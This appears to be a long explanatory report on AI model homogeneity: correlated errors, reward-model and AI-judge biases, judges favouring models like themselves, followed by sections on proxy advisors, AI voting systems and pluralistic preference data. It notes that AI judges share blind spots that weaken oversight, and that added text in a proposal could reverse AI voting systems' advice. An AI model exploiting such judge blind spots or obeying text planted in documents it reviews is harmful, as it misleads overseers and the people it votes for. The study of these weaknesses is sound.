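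The researchers tested the effect of sharing training data, using tasks such as predicting from US census records whether someone has a job or health insurance. They trained the models for different tasks either on the same people's records or on separate samples of the same population. Sharing records generally, but not always, raised H. It hardly changed the error rates, so someone who checked only accuracy would have missed the effect.

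Sharing an underlying model gave mixed results. One test asked whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or necklaces. Models built on CLIP, a widely used image model, had a lower H than models trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch all learned the quirks of one small collection, while CLIP learned from far more varied images. In tests on text, leaving the shared model unchanged produced the highest H, but a method that could change only 0.08% of its parameters scored about the same as one that could change them all.

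The number of parts that models share is a poor guide to how alike they will be. An evaluator is an unusual part because it changes which answers a model tends to give instead of supplying the model's knowledge. Its effect depends on how hard the developer trains the model to score well.

### One evaluator, two models

Suppose model X gives answer A half the time and model Y gives it 20% of the time, and both otherwise give answer B. Their developers train them with the same evaluator, which scores A two points higher than B. Under the reweighting formula for ideal training, with a β of 1, this multiplies the odds of A by exp(2), or about 7.4. Model X's odds rise from 1 to 7.4, a probability of 88%. Model Y's odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85, a probability of 65%.

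| A's lead in score (β = 1) | Model X gives A | Model Y gives A | Gap | Chance that X and Y give the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 40% | 33 points | 46% |
| 2 | 88% | 65% | 23 points | 61% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% | 5 points | 92% |

A lead of one point makes the models slightly less alike, because model X starts at 50%, where the same change in odds moves a probability most. Strong training makes them nearly identical. Halving β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, has the same effect as doubling the lead, so whether two developers' models converge under a shared evaluator can depend on how they set β.

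The models could also converge without sharing an evaluator. If model Y's developer used a different evaluator that preferred A by three points, model Y would give A 83% of the time, not far from model X's 98%. If that evaluator instead preferred B by four points, model Y would give A less than 1% of the time. The effect of sharing is therefore how much more alike the models become than they would have with separate evaluators, which is small if evaluators mostly agree.

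### Similar mistakes

Two good models will often agree because they are both right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks at pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

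Random picking is a weak baseline because good test questions include tempting wrong answers, and people who get them wrong probably also agree more than a third of the time. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, and a shared architecture added about 8 points on the second. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced a connection. This suggests that the two share an underlying model, not just an evaluator.

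Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model picked at random. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Every firm was hiring for the same job, so some of these applicants were presumably a poor fit, but the result shows that using different models can do little to protect applicants from being rejected everywhere.

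### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how AI models respond to requests with no correct answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time." They collected 50 answers to each of 100 requests from each of 25 models, then scored how similar pairs of answers were, using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear but may include shared data and training on other models' output.

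These similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how different two answers to the same request can be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this using answers from 43 of the models in the original project. Two answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The low end of Jiang and colleagues' range is therefore about what two answers with different ideas would score.

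Some of the effect remains after this correction. Answers that one model gave to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also had an AI model label what each metaphor compared time to, which avoids similarity scores. Of 2,150 answers from the 43 models, 90% compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither study compared the models' answers with people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but dropped the comparison because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

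Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, comes closest to filling this gap. He asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, eight times each, and counted exact matches. For 20 of the categories, he could compare the models with US students surveyed in about 2004.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Named an oak when asked for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Named an orange when asked for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
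| Gave the group's most common answer, average of 20 categories | 69% | 36% |

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. The comparison isn't exact, because the students were listing as many examples as they could and only their first answers count. But the students were a fairly uniform group, and a broader sample of people would probably have given more varied answers. This is better evidence than the similarity scores that models are more alike than people, at least for one-word choices.

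It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models from different companies were asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, their answers grew more similar, with the average distance between them falling from about 0.50 to below 0.40. The study scored each model's whole list of uses as a single text, so a shared way of laying out lists could account for part of the fall. On Jiang and colleagues' more varied requests, the distance fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Parikh found no general trend after separating small models from large ones. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families had become more conventional, but several of the newest Claude models had become less so.

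### Biases common to many evaluators

Developers who use different reward models may still reward the same things. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. All five penalized expressions of uncertainty, scoring a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer contained such a phrase, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Developers could therefore all end up with overconfident models even if they had never shared a reward model.

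Whether length raised or lowered an answer's score depended on which reward model a developer chose. An older model gave long answers higher scores, while several newer ones penalized length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they tried to remove the older bias.

The five reward models are not fully independent, because three of them belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and learned from the same preference data. The shared bias can also be reduced. The researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging, and removing it reduced the penalty in all five.

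AI judges have common blind spots too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is really worth with the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten openly available judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. Differences in model family, style of instructions or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. A developer who replaces one judge with another, or averages several, therefore gets some of the independence that the jury theorem requires, but much less than the number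 of judges suggests.

A judge can also favour models that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. To measure how similar a judge and a model were, they compared the two on multiple-choice versions of the questions and calculated

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

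where expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, for example, would both be right on 81% of questions even if they had nothing in common.

Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. This was partly because those models were more accurate, but after they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A large Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although on the multiple-choice questions the Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark it as correct. The researchers measured only the marks, so it is an inference that training with such a judge would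 pull every model towards the judge's own answers.

### Where reward models disagree

Christian and colleagues compared how reward models rank words and found that the models are still far from interchangeable. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, even when the comparison separates them by training data. Developers whose reward models are built on different language models may therefore be pushing their models in slightly different directions.

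Even the same data can produce different evaluators. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained independently on one collection of preference data. Their scores for the same answer had an average variance of more than 4, or a standard deviation of about two points. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because one reward model may score every answer higher than another by the same amount, which doesn't affect training.

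The choice of evaluator should matter most where people have no clear common preference. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and compared them with scores from reward models and AI judges. The scores matched people's average ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. Any evaluator would show part of this drop, because there is less variation in quality to predict. Even so, a reward model often scores one of two equally popular answers clearly higher. Developers who share that reward model will all train their models towards the same answer, although people like the other one just as much. If they instead use separate reward models that favour different answers, the variety will roughly survive.

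### Likeness without a shared evaluator

Much of the similarity between models appears before any evaluator has scored their answers. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and then train it on preferences or rewards. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, two openly documented families of models, after each stage. Each model's answers to the same request were already very similar after fine-tuning, and the later stages made them only slightly more so.

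Parikh's one-word questions show the same pattern between models. The table gives the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models he tested.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

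Some of the first jump comes from the models learning to answer questions at all, but their preferences were already partly in place before tuning. Parikh compared the probabilities that the untuned models gave to about six leading answers in each category. The most common answer received the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

Fortier and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly reveals preferences from pretraining. They gave three untuned models, from Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and Alibaba, the phrase "Sure! Happy to help." followed by the opening words of a metaphor. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. For time, the Meta model chose a river and the other two chose a thief. When the researchers added one example comparing time with a sandwich to the fine-tuning data of a Meta model, the model still wrote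 about rivers. It learned the sandwich comparison after seeing the example five to seven times. Training can therefore introduce an unusual answer if the signal is strong enough, and an evaluator that scores many thousands of answers can provide a much stronger signal than one example.

This evidence is also a weak test of evaluators' effect, at least for Olmo 3, whose developers made only limited use of AI judges. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that earlier studies most consistently traced uniform answers to post-training. That need not contradict Fortier and colleagues, since post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

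Imitation is another possible cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three versions of Olmo 3 that started from the same untuned model. One learned by imitating two other AI models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and lost 62% of the variety in its answers at that stage. Another had then learned from a broader mix of sources, and had lost 38% at the same stage. But the version with broader sources lost a further 23% of its original variety in preference training, compared with 4% for the first, and both ended up with a little over a third. A third version went straight to reinforcement learning and kept 93%, although its rewards depended little on how it wrote stories.

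Karouzos and colleagues measured variety within each model, not similarity between models. Still, if several developers train their models to imitate the same two teachers, those models could easily become alike. The teachers' own training also complicates the argument that similarity comes before evaluators. They had been trained with rewards, so a new model that imitates their answers could pick up an evaluator's preferences before its developer has used any evaluator.

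Finally, models may agree because one answer is better. On a set of Python programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attribute about 62% of the lost variety to the disappearance of wrong answers, which is an improvement. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained when they looked only at correct answers. Quality can't explain why models choose the same wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' data, and it seems unlikely to explain why a model would choose an oak over a maple.

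### Changing only the evaluator

A researcher could isolate the effect of sharing an evaluator by training each of two different starting models with each of two evaluators, using the same requests and settings throughout. If sharing matters, two models trained with the same evaluator should end up more alike than two trained with different ones. Varying β would show how much the effect depends on the strength of training. None of these studies of language models ran that experiment. The earlier comparison of reward models built from Llama and Gemma held the preference data fixed and varied the starting model, but it examined only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

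Two DeepSeek models in Parikh's census, V3-0324 and V3.2, descend from the same base model but were trained differently afterwards, so comparing them is a partial substitute for an experiment that changes only the evaluator. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. Their most common answers differed in 40 categories. Later training can therefore make models built on the same base quite different. But DeepSeek changed much more than the evaluator between the two, and the gap narrowed when Parikh asked for each model's single most likely answer.

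The closest experiment to testing a shared training signal comes from computer vision. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examines nine image models before and after they learned from the same teacher model, which had been trained on people's judgments about which objects are alike. The study scored how closely each model's internal representation of objects matched those of other models. The score rose in eight of the nine, from 0.203 to 0.258 on average. A shared signal can therefore make different models more alike, but this teacher supplied examples to imitate, not scores to maximize. The study also used only one teacher, so the models might have converged just as much if each had learned human judgments from a different one.

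## What has been done about proxy advisors, and what has AI changed?

US politicians and regulators have spent years trying to weaken ISS and Glass Lewis, but have mostly lost in court. They have since turned to the funds that buy the advice. Meanwhile, Glass Lewis has decided to drop its standard recommendations, and two large banks have switched to their own AI systems.

### Critics and defenders

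Brian Daly heads the SEC division that oversees investment managers. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026) described proxy advisors as a "small oligopoly" that can impose its social and political views on much of the US market without owning a share. He partly blamed the SEC, which had indicated in a series of letters, since withdrawn, that managers could avoid their own conflicts of interest by outsourcing votes to a proxy advisor. Managers then began outsourcing ordinary votes too, and Daly said the SEC was slow to step in.

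Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, also accuses the advisors of supplying inaccurate data. There is little evidence on their accuracy. According to Lux and colleagues, ACCF found 107 filings from 2016 to 2018 in which companies disputed an advisor's work, alleging 39 factual errors and 51 analytical ones. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, replies that most of these "errors" are disagreements about method. Thirty-nine alleged factual errors in three years is a small number for firms that cover thousands of companies, but the true number could be much higher because few companies bother to file, as Ertimur found for executive pay.

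The Council also backed ISS in court against the SEC. The advisors say they provide independent research, and ISS argues that many ballot items aren't suited to financial analysis (*More State Action*, 2026).

The critics have a stronger case about executive pay than about social and political matters. ISS probably moves well over 10% of votes when it opposes a pay package. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that no environmental proposal won a majority in 2025 or 2026. Any power the advisors have to impose their views on the environment therefore does not come from winning votes.

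### Rules for the advisors

The SEC's main attempt to regulate proxy advisors relied on a 1934 law that lets it regulate anyone who "solicits" a shareholder's vote. In 2020 it adopted a rule that counted paid voting advice as solicitation. An advisor would have had to file its recommendations with the SEC unless it disclosed its conflicts of interest, gave companies its advice no later than its clients received it, and had a way of telling clients how a company had responded.

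The SEC suspended enforcement in 2021 and withdrew the last two conditions in 2022, after a change of administration. In 2024 a federal court threw out the SEC's definition of soliciting, which had covered proxy advice. The SEC dropped its appeal, but the National Association of Manufacturers continued and lost in July 2025. In *Institutional Shareholder Services, Inc. v. SEC*, Judge Henderson (2025) consulted dictionaries from the 1930s, which defined soliciting as asking or pleading for something, and concluded that an advisor does not solicit when it tells a client how to vote at the client's request and for a fee. The ruling also removed the requirement to disclose conflicts of interest, which the SEC had kept in 2022.

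The rule might not have changed many votes. Ertimur found that companies' replies seldom change the advice or the vote, and some funds would have voted before a reply arrived. Disclosure of conflicts might have been more useful, since outsiders still can't tell which companies buy consulting from ISS.

Several states have passed their own disclosure laws. Texas acted in 2025, and Ballotpedia's *Five states enact proxy advisor disclosure laws* (2026) reports that Tennessee, Oklahoma, Indiana, Kentucky and Kansas followed in 2026. Under the Texas law, an advisor must make detailed disclosures when its advice isn't based solely on shareholders' financial interests. The Kansas and Indiana laws apply when an advisor recommends voting against management without a written financial analysis. Bloomberg Law's *Proxy Firms Expand First Amendment Legal Fight Into More States* reports that the advisor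 must then clearly disclose the lack of analysis to shareholders and on its website. Glass Lewis argues that this forces it to disparage itself unless it agrees with management.

Judges have sided with the advisors so far, though only in preliminary rulings. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked Texas from enforcing its law against the two firms, finding that it discriminated by viewpoint, was too vague and conflicted with federal pension law (quoted in ESG News' *Federal Judge Blocks Texas’ Anti-ESG Proxy Advisory Law From Taking Effect*). In June 2026 other judges blocked the Kansas and Indiana laws shortly before they were due to take effect. Indiana appealed in July (Climate Case Chart's *Institutional Shareholder Services Inc. v. Rokita*), and the advisors have also challenged Kentucky's law.

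Besides raising free speech concerns, the Kansas and Indiana laws require a warning for unresearched advice to oppose management but not for unresearched advice to support it. In Buechel and colleagues' model, an advisor improves decisions by sometimes disagreeing with the board, so a rule that burdens only disagreement would discourage the most useful advice.

In December 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14366, directing federal agencies to review their rules on proxy advisors. A month earlier, the administration was considering a broad ban on voting recommendations, according to Mercer's *Evolving rules on proxy advisors, engagements and proposals* (2025), but the order did not impose one. The Labor Department has since issued guidance on when an advisor could be a fiduciary of a pension plan, and so owe the plan a legal duty of loyalty. But Ahmadi's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026)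 found that no agency had adopted sweeping new rules by mid-2026.

In August 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a letter it had sent ISS in 1987. Companies can ask the department whether it would challenge a planned business under competition law, and the letter told ISS that it had "no current intention" of doing so, on the understanding that ISS would advise only on voting and corporate governance. ISS now also sells consulting to companies, so the department says the letter no longer fits ISS's business. It added that proxy advice is "not inherently problematic", though it is concerned about how concentrated the market is.

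*DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter* (Gerking, Folio and George, 2026) points out that the Justice Department did not accuse ISS of breaking the law when it withdrew the letter. The withdrawal removed an assurance that had never bound the department. The greater legal risk probably comes from lawsuits that Florida, Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia have filed against ISS since late 2025, accusing it of breaking competition or consumer protection law by promoting sustainability over returns. No court has ruled on those claims.

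The advisors have nevertheless changed some of their advice. ISS no longer considers diversity in its recommendations on US directors, and it now judges environmental and social proposals case by case. Political pressure may have caused these changes, but clients may have too. Shu found that advisors change their recommendations when many investors vote against them.

### Letting funds vote less

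The appeals court's ruling left the SEC's authority over fund managers intact. In its guidance of 2 December 2026, the SEC confirmed that a manager and a client can agree that the manager will not vote, will only vote "abstain", or will vote only on certain matters, such as mergers. The manager must fully disclose the arrangement, and the client must give informed consent. The SEC addressed the guidance mainly to index funds and others that follow a fixed formula. When a mutual fund is the client, its board decides how much voting authority the manager has, so the fund can consent without anyone asking its investors.

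The guidance also covers two ways for a manager to vote without applying its own view, as *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) explains. In mirror voting, the manager splits the fund's votes in the same proportions as other shareholders' votes. In pass-through voting, the fund's investors state their preferences or choose from a menu of policies, and the manager splits the fund's votes to match.

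Suppose a company has 100 shares and an index fund owns 20 of them. The other shareholders vote 39 of their 80 shares for a proposal and 21 against, and leave 20 unvoted. The fund's manager opposes the proposal, but investors who own a quarter of the fund choose voting policies that support it.

| What the fund does | For | Against | Wins a majority of votes cast? | Wins a majority of all 100 shares? |
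|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes the manager's view | 39 | 41 | No | No |
| Does not vote, or abstains | 39 | 21 | Yes | No |
| Mirror voting | 52 | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Pass-through voting | 44 | 36 | Yes | No |

Abstaining differs from not voting because abstentions count towards the quorum, the minimum number of shares that must be represented for a meeting to be valid. *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026) reports that about 3% of meetings would lack a quorum if index funds stayed away. Some companies also count abstentions as votes against, which would defeat this proposal by 41 to 39.

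Supporters of mirror voting want index funds to stop deciding elections. In the example, mirroring keeps support at 65% of the votes cast, the same as if the fund had not voted. But it also adds 13 votes in favour, which is enough to pass a proposal that needs more than half of all shares, as mergers commonly do. So whether mirroring is neutral depends on the voting rule. In *Mirroring the Market*, Atkinson and Macey (2026) also dispute that mirroring is neutral.

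In practice the difference would seldom matter. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy calculate that mirroring other shareholders would have changed fewer than 0.5% of outcomes, partly because most votes are so lopsided that hardly anything would change them. But they find that mirroring management or proxy advisors would have had large effects, especially on contentious items.

Mirror voting could also strengthen the proxy advisors. Suppose that 12 of the 60 votes in the example come from funds that follow ISS. If the index fund votes its own view, these make up 15% of the 80 votes cast. If it mirrors the other 60 votes, the ISS followers' share of the influence rises to 20%. The largest index fund managers often vote against ISS's advice, so they currently act as a counterweight. EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins,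 in a speech the day after the guidance came out, urged managers to rely less on any single source of advice. If many index funds turn to mirroring, voting overall could come to rely more on a single source.

### What fund investors choose

Pass-through voting is growing fast. Vanguard's programme had 507,000 participants with $151.3 billion in July 2026, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier. Across the industry, more than 900 funds offered pass-through voting in the year to June 2026, compared with about 400 the year before.

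Vanguard's participants mostly chose policies close to what already existed. Weighted by assets, 38% of selections were for a policy of voting with the company's board, 28% were for the fund's own policy, and only 1% were for mirror voting. The remaining third went to other policies, so the programme added some variety. But the average participant had nearly $300,000 in the programme, and weighting by assets favours the wealthiest, so these choices are weak evidence of what ordinary savers want.

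In a survey for Vanguard, 85% of 914 investors said it was important for managers to consider their preferences. Saying so takes less effort than choosing a voting policy, and investors can choose a policy without looking at any proposals. Fund managers' menus can also include policies written by ISS or Glass Lewis. An investor who picks one of these transfers the vote from the fund manager to a proxy advisor.

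### Glass Lewis drops its benchmark

From 2027 Glass Lewis will replace its benchmark with policies that differ from client to client. Mercer lists four frameworks clients will be able to choose from: management-aligned, governance fundamentals, active owner and sustainability-focused. ISS will keep its benchmark, but it has also begun selling research reports without recommendations.

The direct effect on votes may be small. In Hu, Malenko and Zytnick's data, clients without a custom policy held only about 10% of the shares voted on Glass Lewis's platform. If the same proportion applies to the 42% of advised assets that Shu attributes to Glass Lewis, the change forces owners of about 4% of advised shares to make a new choice. That figure will be higher if clients who had only slightly adjusted the benchmark also have to start again.

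If most clients who never wrote a policy pick the same framework, it will in effect become Glass Lewis's new benchmark. If they choose different ones, their votes will become more varied, though based on the model of competing advisors, this could make the collective result better or worse. Companies will have no single Glass Lewis policy to satisfy, but they will still have ISS's.

Some companies are creating defaults that favour themselves. ExxonMobil lets individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with its board, which they can override or cancel at any time. About 75% of the shares held by individuals went unvoted at its 2025 meeting, so the programme could bring in many votes. Shareholders who sign up would be robo-voting with management, much as some funds do with ISS.

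### JPMorgan and Wells Fargo

JPMorgan's asset management arm cut ties with proxy advisors in January 2026 and turned to an in-house AI system called Proxy IQ. Later that month, Wells Fargo's wealth and investment management business also announced an internal voting system, saying it wanted to "take more direct responsibility" for its votes. Together the two banks manage more than $7 trillion, including $4.8 trillion at JPMorgan, according to Lux and colleagues. Those totals can include bonds and other assets that carry no votes, so the systems cover considerably less than $7 trillion of shares.

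The banks have disclosed much less about how the systems work. The political scientist Andrew Hall complained that JPMorgan had put no "meat on the bone" when it described Proxy IQ. Without seeing the instructions the system follows, outsiders cannot tell whether JPMorgan wrote a distinctive policy or one that closely resembles the benchmark it used to buy. They also need to know how often JPMorgan's staff overrule the system. If an AI model only summarizes documents, the analyst still makes the decision, but if it fills in ballots, analysts could pay as little attention to them as to pre-filled ballots from ISS.

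The SEC has encouraged the use of AI, within limits. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) quotes the SEC's Daly calling AI tools a "compelling opportunity" for managers with large portfolios. But he said that systems able to carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgment.

### An AI copy of ISS

Hall built two voting systems to see what something like Proxy IQ could do, as he describes in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. One was meant to represent him. He worked with Anthropic's Claude to write down his views on corporate governance, then gave the system a shareholder proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI business. The system recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given.

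The other system was meant to imitate ISS. Hall wrote instructions that set out ISS's principles, such as holding boards accountable and linking pay to performance, and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model. He then compared its recommendations on 35 real shareholder proposals with ISS's. More than 90% of them matched (at least 32 of the 35).

With so few proposals, 32 matches are consistent with a true match rate anywhere from about 78% to 97%. The test also lacks a baseline. ISS backed over 70% of shareholder proposals in 2016 and 2017, and in years like those a system that supported every proposal would have matched it more than 70% of the time. Hall says he got the result "with the right prompt", so he may have adjusted the instructions until they suited these proposals. Some of ISS's recommendations might also have been in the model's training data. A fairer test would fix the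 instructions first and then try them on proposals from a later season.

Agreement with ISS also shifted noticeably when Hall's instructions emphasized "long-term shareholder value" rather than "stakeholder accountability". The instructions therefore set the system's slant, so a bank that replaces ISS with AI still has to choose one. Hall also found that adding text to a proposal could reverse both systems' advice.

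### A few systems or many views?

Hall warns that a few AI systems could replace the two dominant firms. He imagines three systems controlling 80% of proxy votes within five years, with companies and activists writing their proposals to suit them. The 80% is a guess, but companies have long designed share plans to fall just inside ISS's limits. An AI system might be easier to write for than a committee of analysts, because anyone can query it thousands of times.

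The opposite argument is that AI makes customized advice cheap enough for small funds. Funds buy standard advice because their own research is rarely worth its cost. In the earlier example, it was worth only about $19. An AI model can read a proxy statement for less than that and apply whatever views the fund gives it. Hall's personal system suggests this can work, at least for one person and one proposal. If thousands of small funds did the same, each could vote on its own priorities without hiring an analyst, and the bias that comes from one advisor serving many different clients would largely disappear.

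Investors still have to decide what they want, even when analysis is cheap. Many small institutions never wrote a custom policy for Glass Lewis, and most of the money in Vanguard's programme was voted under a policy of following either the board or the fund. Such investors would probably accept whatever instructions came with an AI system. Hall's warning is therefore most plausible for small funds that buy a finished product, and less so for large managers, who already write their own rules.

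Even funds with different instructions could share mistakes if their systems run on the same AI model. If 50 funds give different weights to profits and emissions, but all use a model that overlooks a director's business dealings with the company, all 50 will treat the director as independent. Using models from several developers would help somewhat, but Kim and colleagues found that different developers' models often choose the same wrong answer.

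AI could thus make shareholders' votes reflect more varied goals while making their factual errors more alike. This would probably improve on following ISS's benchmark for contested proposals about social goals, because shareholders disagree largely about priorities there. It could be worse for a vote that depends on reading a complicated pay plan correctly, since ISS and Glass Lewis at least have separate analysts read the documents.

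JPMorgan's system does not fully match either prediction. It takes votes away from the two advisors, which reduces their hold on the market. But one bank now applies its own policy to the shares of a great many clients, who may have no more say than they did when ISS supplied the advice.

### Votes in 2026

Ahmadi reports that voting was less predictable in the 2026 season, but gives no figures. Randall summarizes figures from the voting platform Broadridge. Average support for shareholder proposals rose from 24.3% in 2025 to 27.9%, and support for executive pay reached a ten-year high. The number of environmental and social proposals that came to a vote fell by 47%.

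None of this shows whether votes became more varied. Average support can rise simply because unpopular proposals disappear from the ballot. Suppose 50 governance proposals average 35% support and 50 environmental and social proposals average 14%, for an overall average of 24.5%. If 47% of the second group disappear and nobody changes how they vote, the average rises to 27.7%, which is almost all of the increase Broadridge reported.

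An average also doesn't show who voted for what. Two funds that each support half of all proposals might agree on every one or on none. To measure variety, a researcher could count how often pairs of fund families voted the same way on the same proposal, using the votes that mutual funds have to publish. The comparison could show whether JPMorgan's funds moved away from ISS after January 2026. Glass Lewis will provide a better test in 2027, because its clients will lose their benchmark while ISS's clients keep theirs.

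## How can AI training represent people who disagree?

When Glass Lewis drops its benchmark in 2027, each client will have to choose a policy closer to its own views. AI researchers are trying to give chatbot users something similar. They start with the preference data, because no later step can recover a disagreement that is missing from it.

### Offering answers that differ

Some people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. Annotators can show which they prefer only if the answers they compare include both. Developers usually generate these answers by running one or more models several times on the same request, and the results tend to be similar.

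In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared what people want with what models write. They surveyed 15,000 people, representative of the populations of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was an ordinary reply from a Llama model. Most requests tested one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression.

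People's choices varied widely along both contrasts in every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o classify the replies. In English, all 21 models' replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression and matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

Some of the variety among people is probably noise, because each person's position on a contrast rests on about seven choices, assuming the two contrasts had equal numbers of requests. Someone who picked at random among the two opposed answers and the balanced one would score below 0.35 or above 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the time. The models' positions vary less by chance because they are averages over many more replies.

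The replies are better evidence of the problem. When a model answered the same request four times, only 15% of the sets of four replies included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that emphasized security. (A 4% chance of a traditional answer in each reply would give that 15%, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15.) Making the models' word choice more random didn't reliably help.

Zhang and colleagues raised the two figures to 60% and 53% by asking one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

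To see whether the added variety helps training, they had GPT-4o act as an annotator who always prefers the answer closer to a given value, and trained Llama models on its choices. With ordinary sets of answers, the trained models expressed that value barely more than the originals did, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied sets, the trained models beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results, so the test shows that models can learn these preferences, but not that people would notice the difference.

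The researchers then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset first released in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 requests, which shows where people disagree.

A model still writes the options that annotators choose from. If it writes stereotyped religious replies, religious annotators may reject them because of the stereotype, and the data will make those annotators look more secular than they are. The dataset also doesn't establish what a developer should do about the disagreements it reveals.

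### When near-copies change the result

Reward models rank answers roughly by their average win rate (the Borda count), so adding even a copy of an existing answer can change the ranking.

Suppose annotators compare three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. A model then writes a second food description that is almost the same as the first, and people are evenly split between the two food descriptions.

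| Description | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Average win rate | Average with two food descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | – | 60% | 55% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| Art | 40% | – | 70% | 55% | 60% |
| Food | 45% | 30% | – | 37.5% | 41.7% |

Romance wins at first, but art wins once there are two food descriptions, because art does especially well against food. Nobody's preferences have changed.

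*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) prevents this by giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the data. An answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so two near-copies split roughly the weight one would have had alone. In the example, each food description would count half, and romance would win again with 57.5%. The paper proves that with these weights, adding a close enough copy hardly changes any answer's score.

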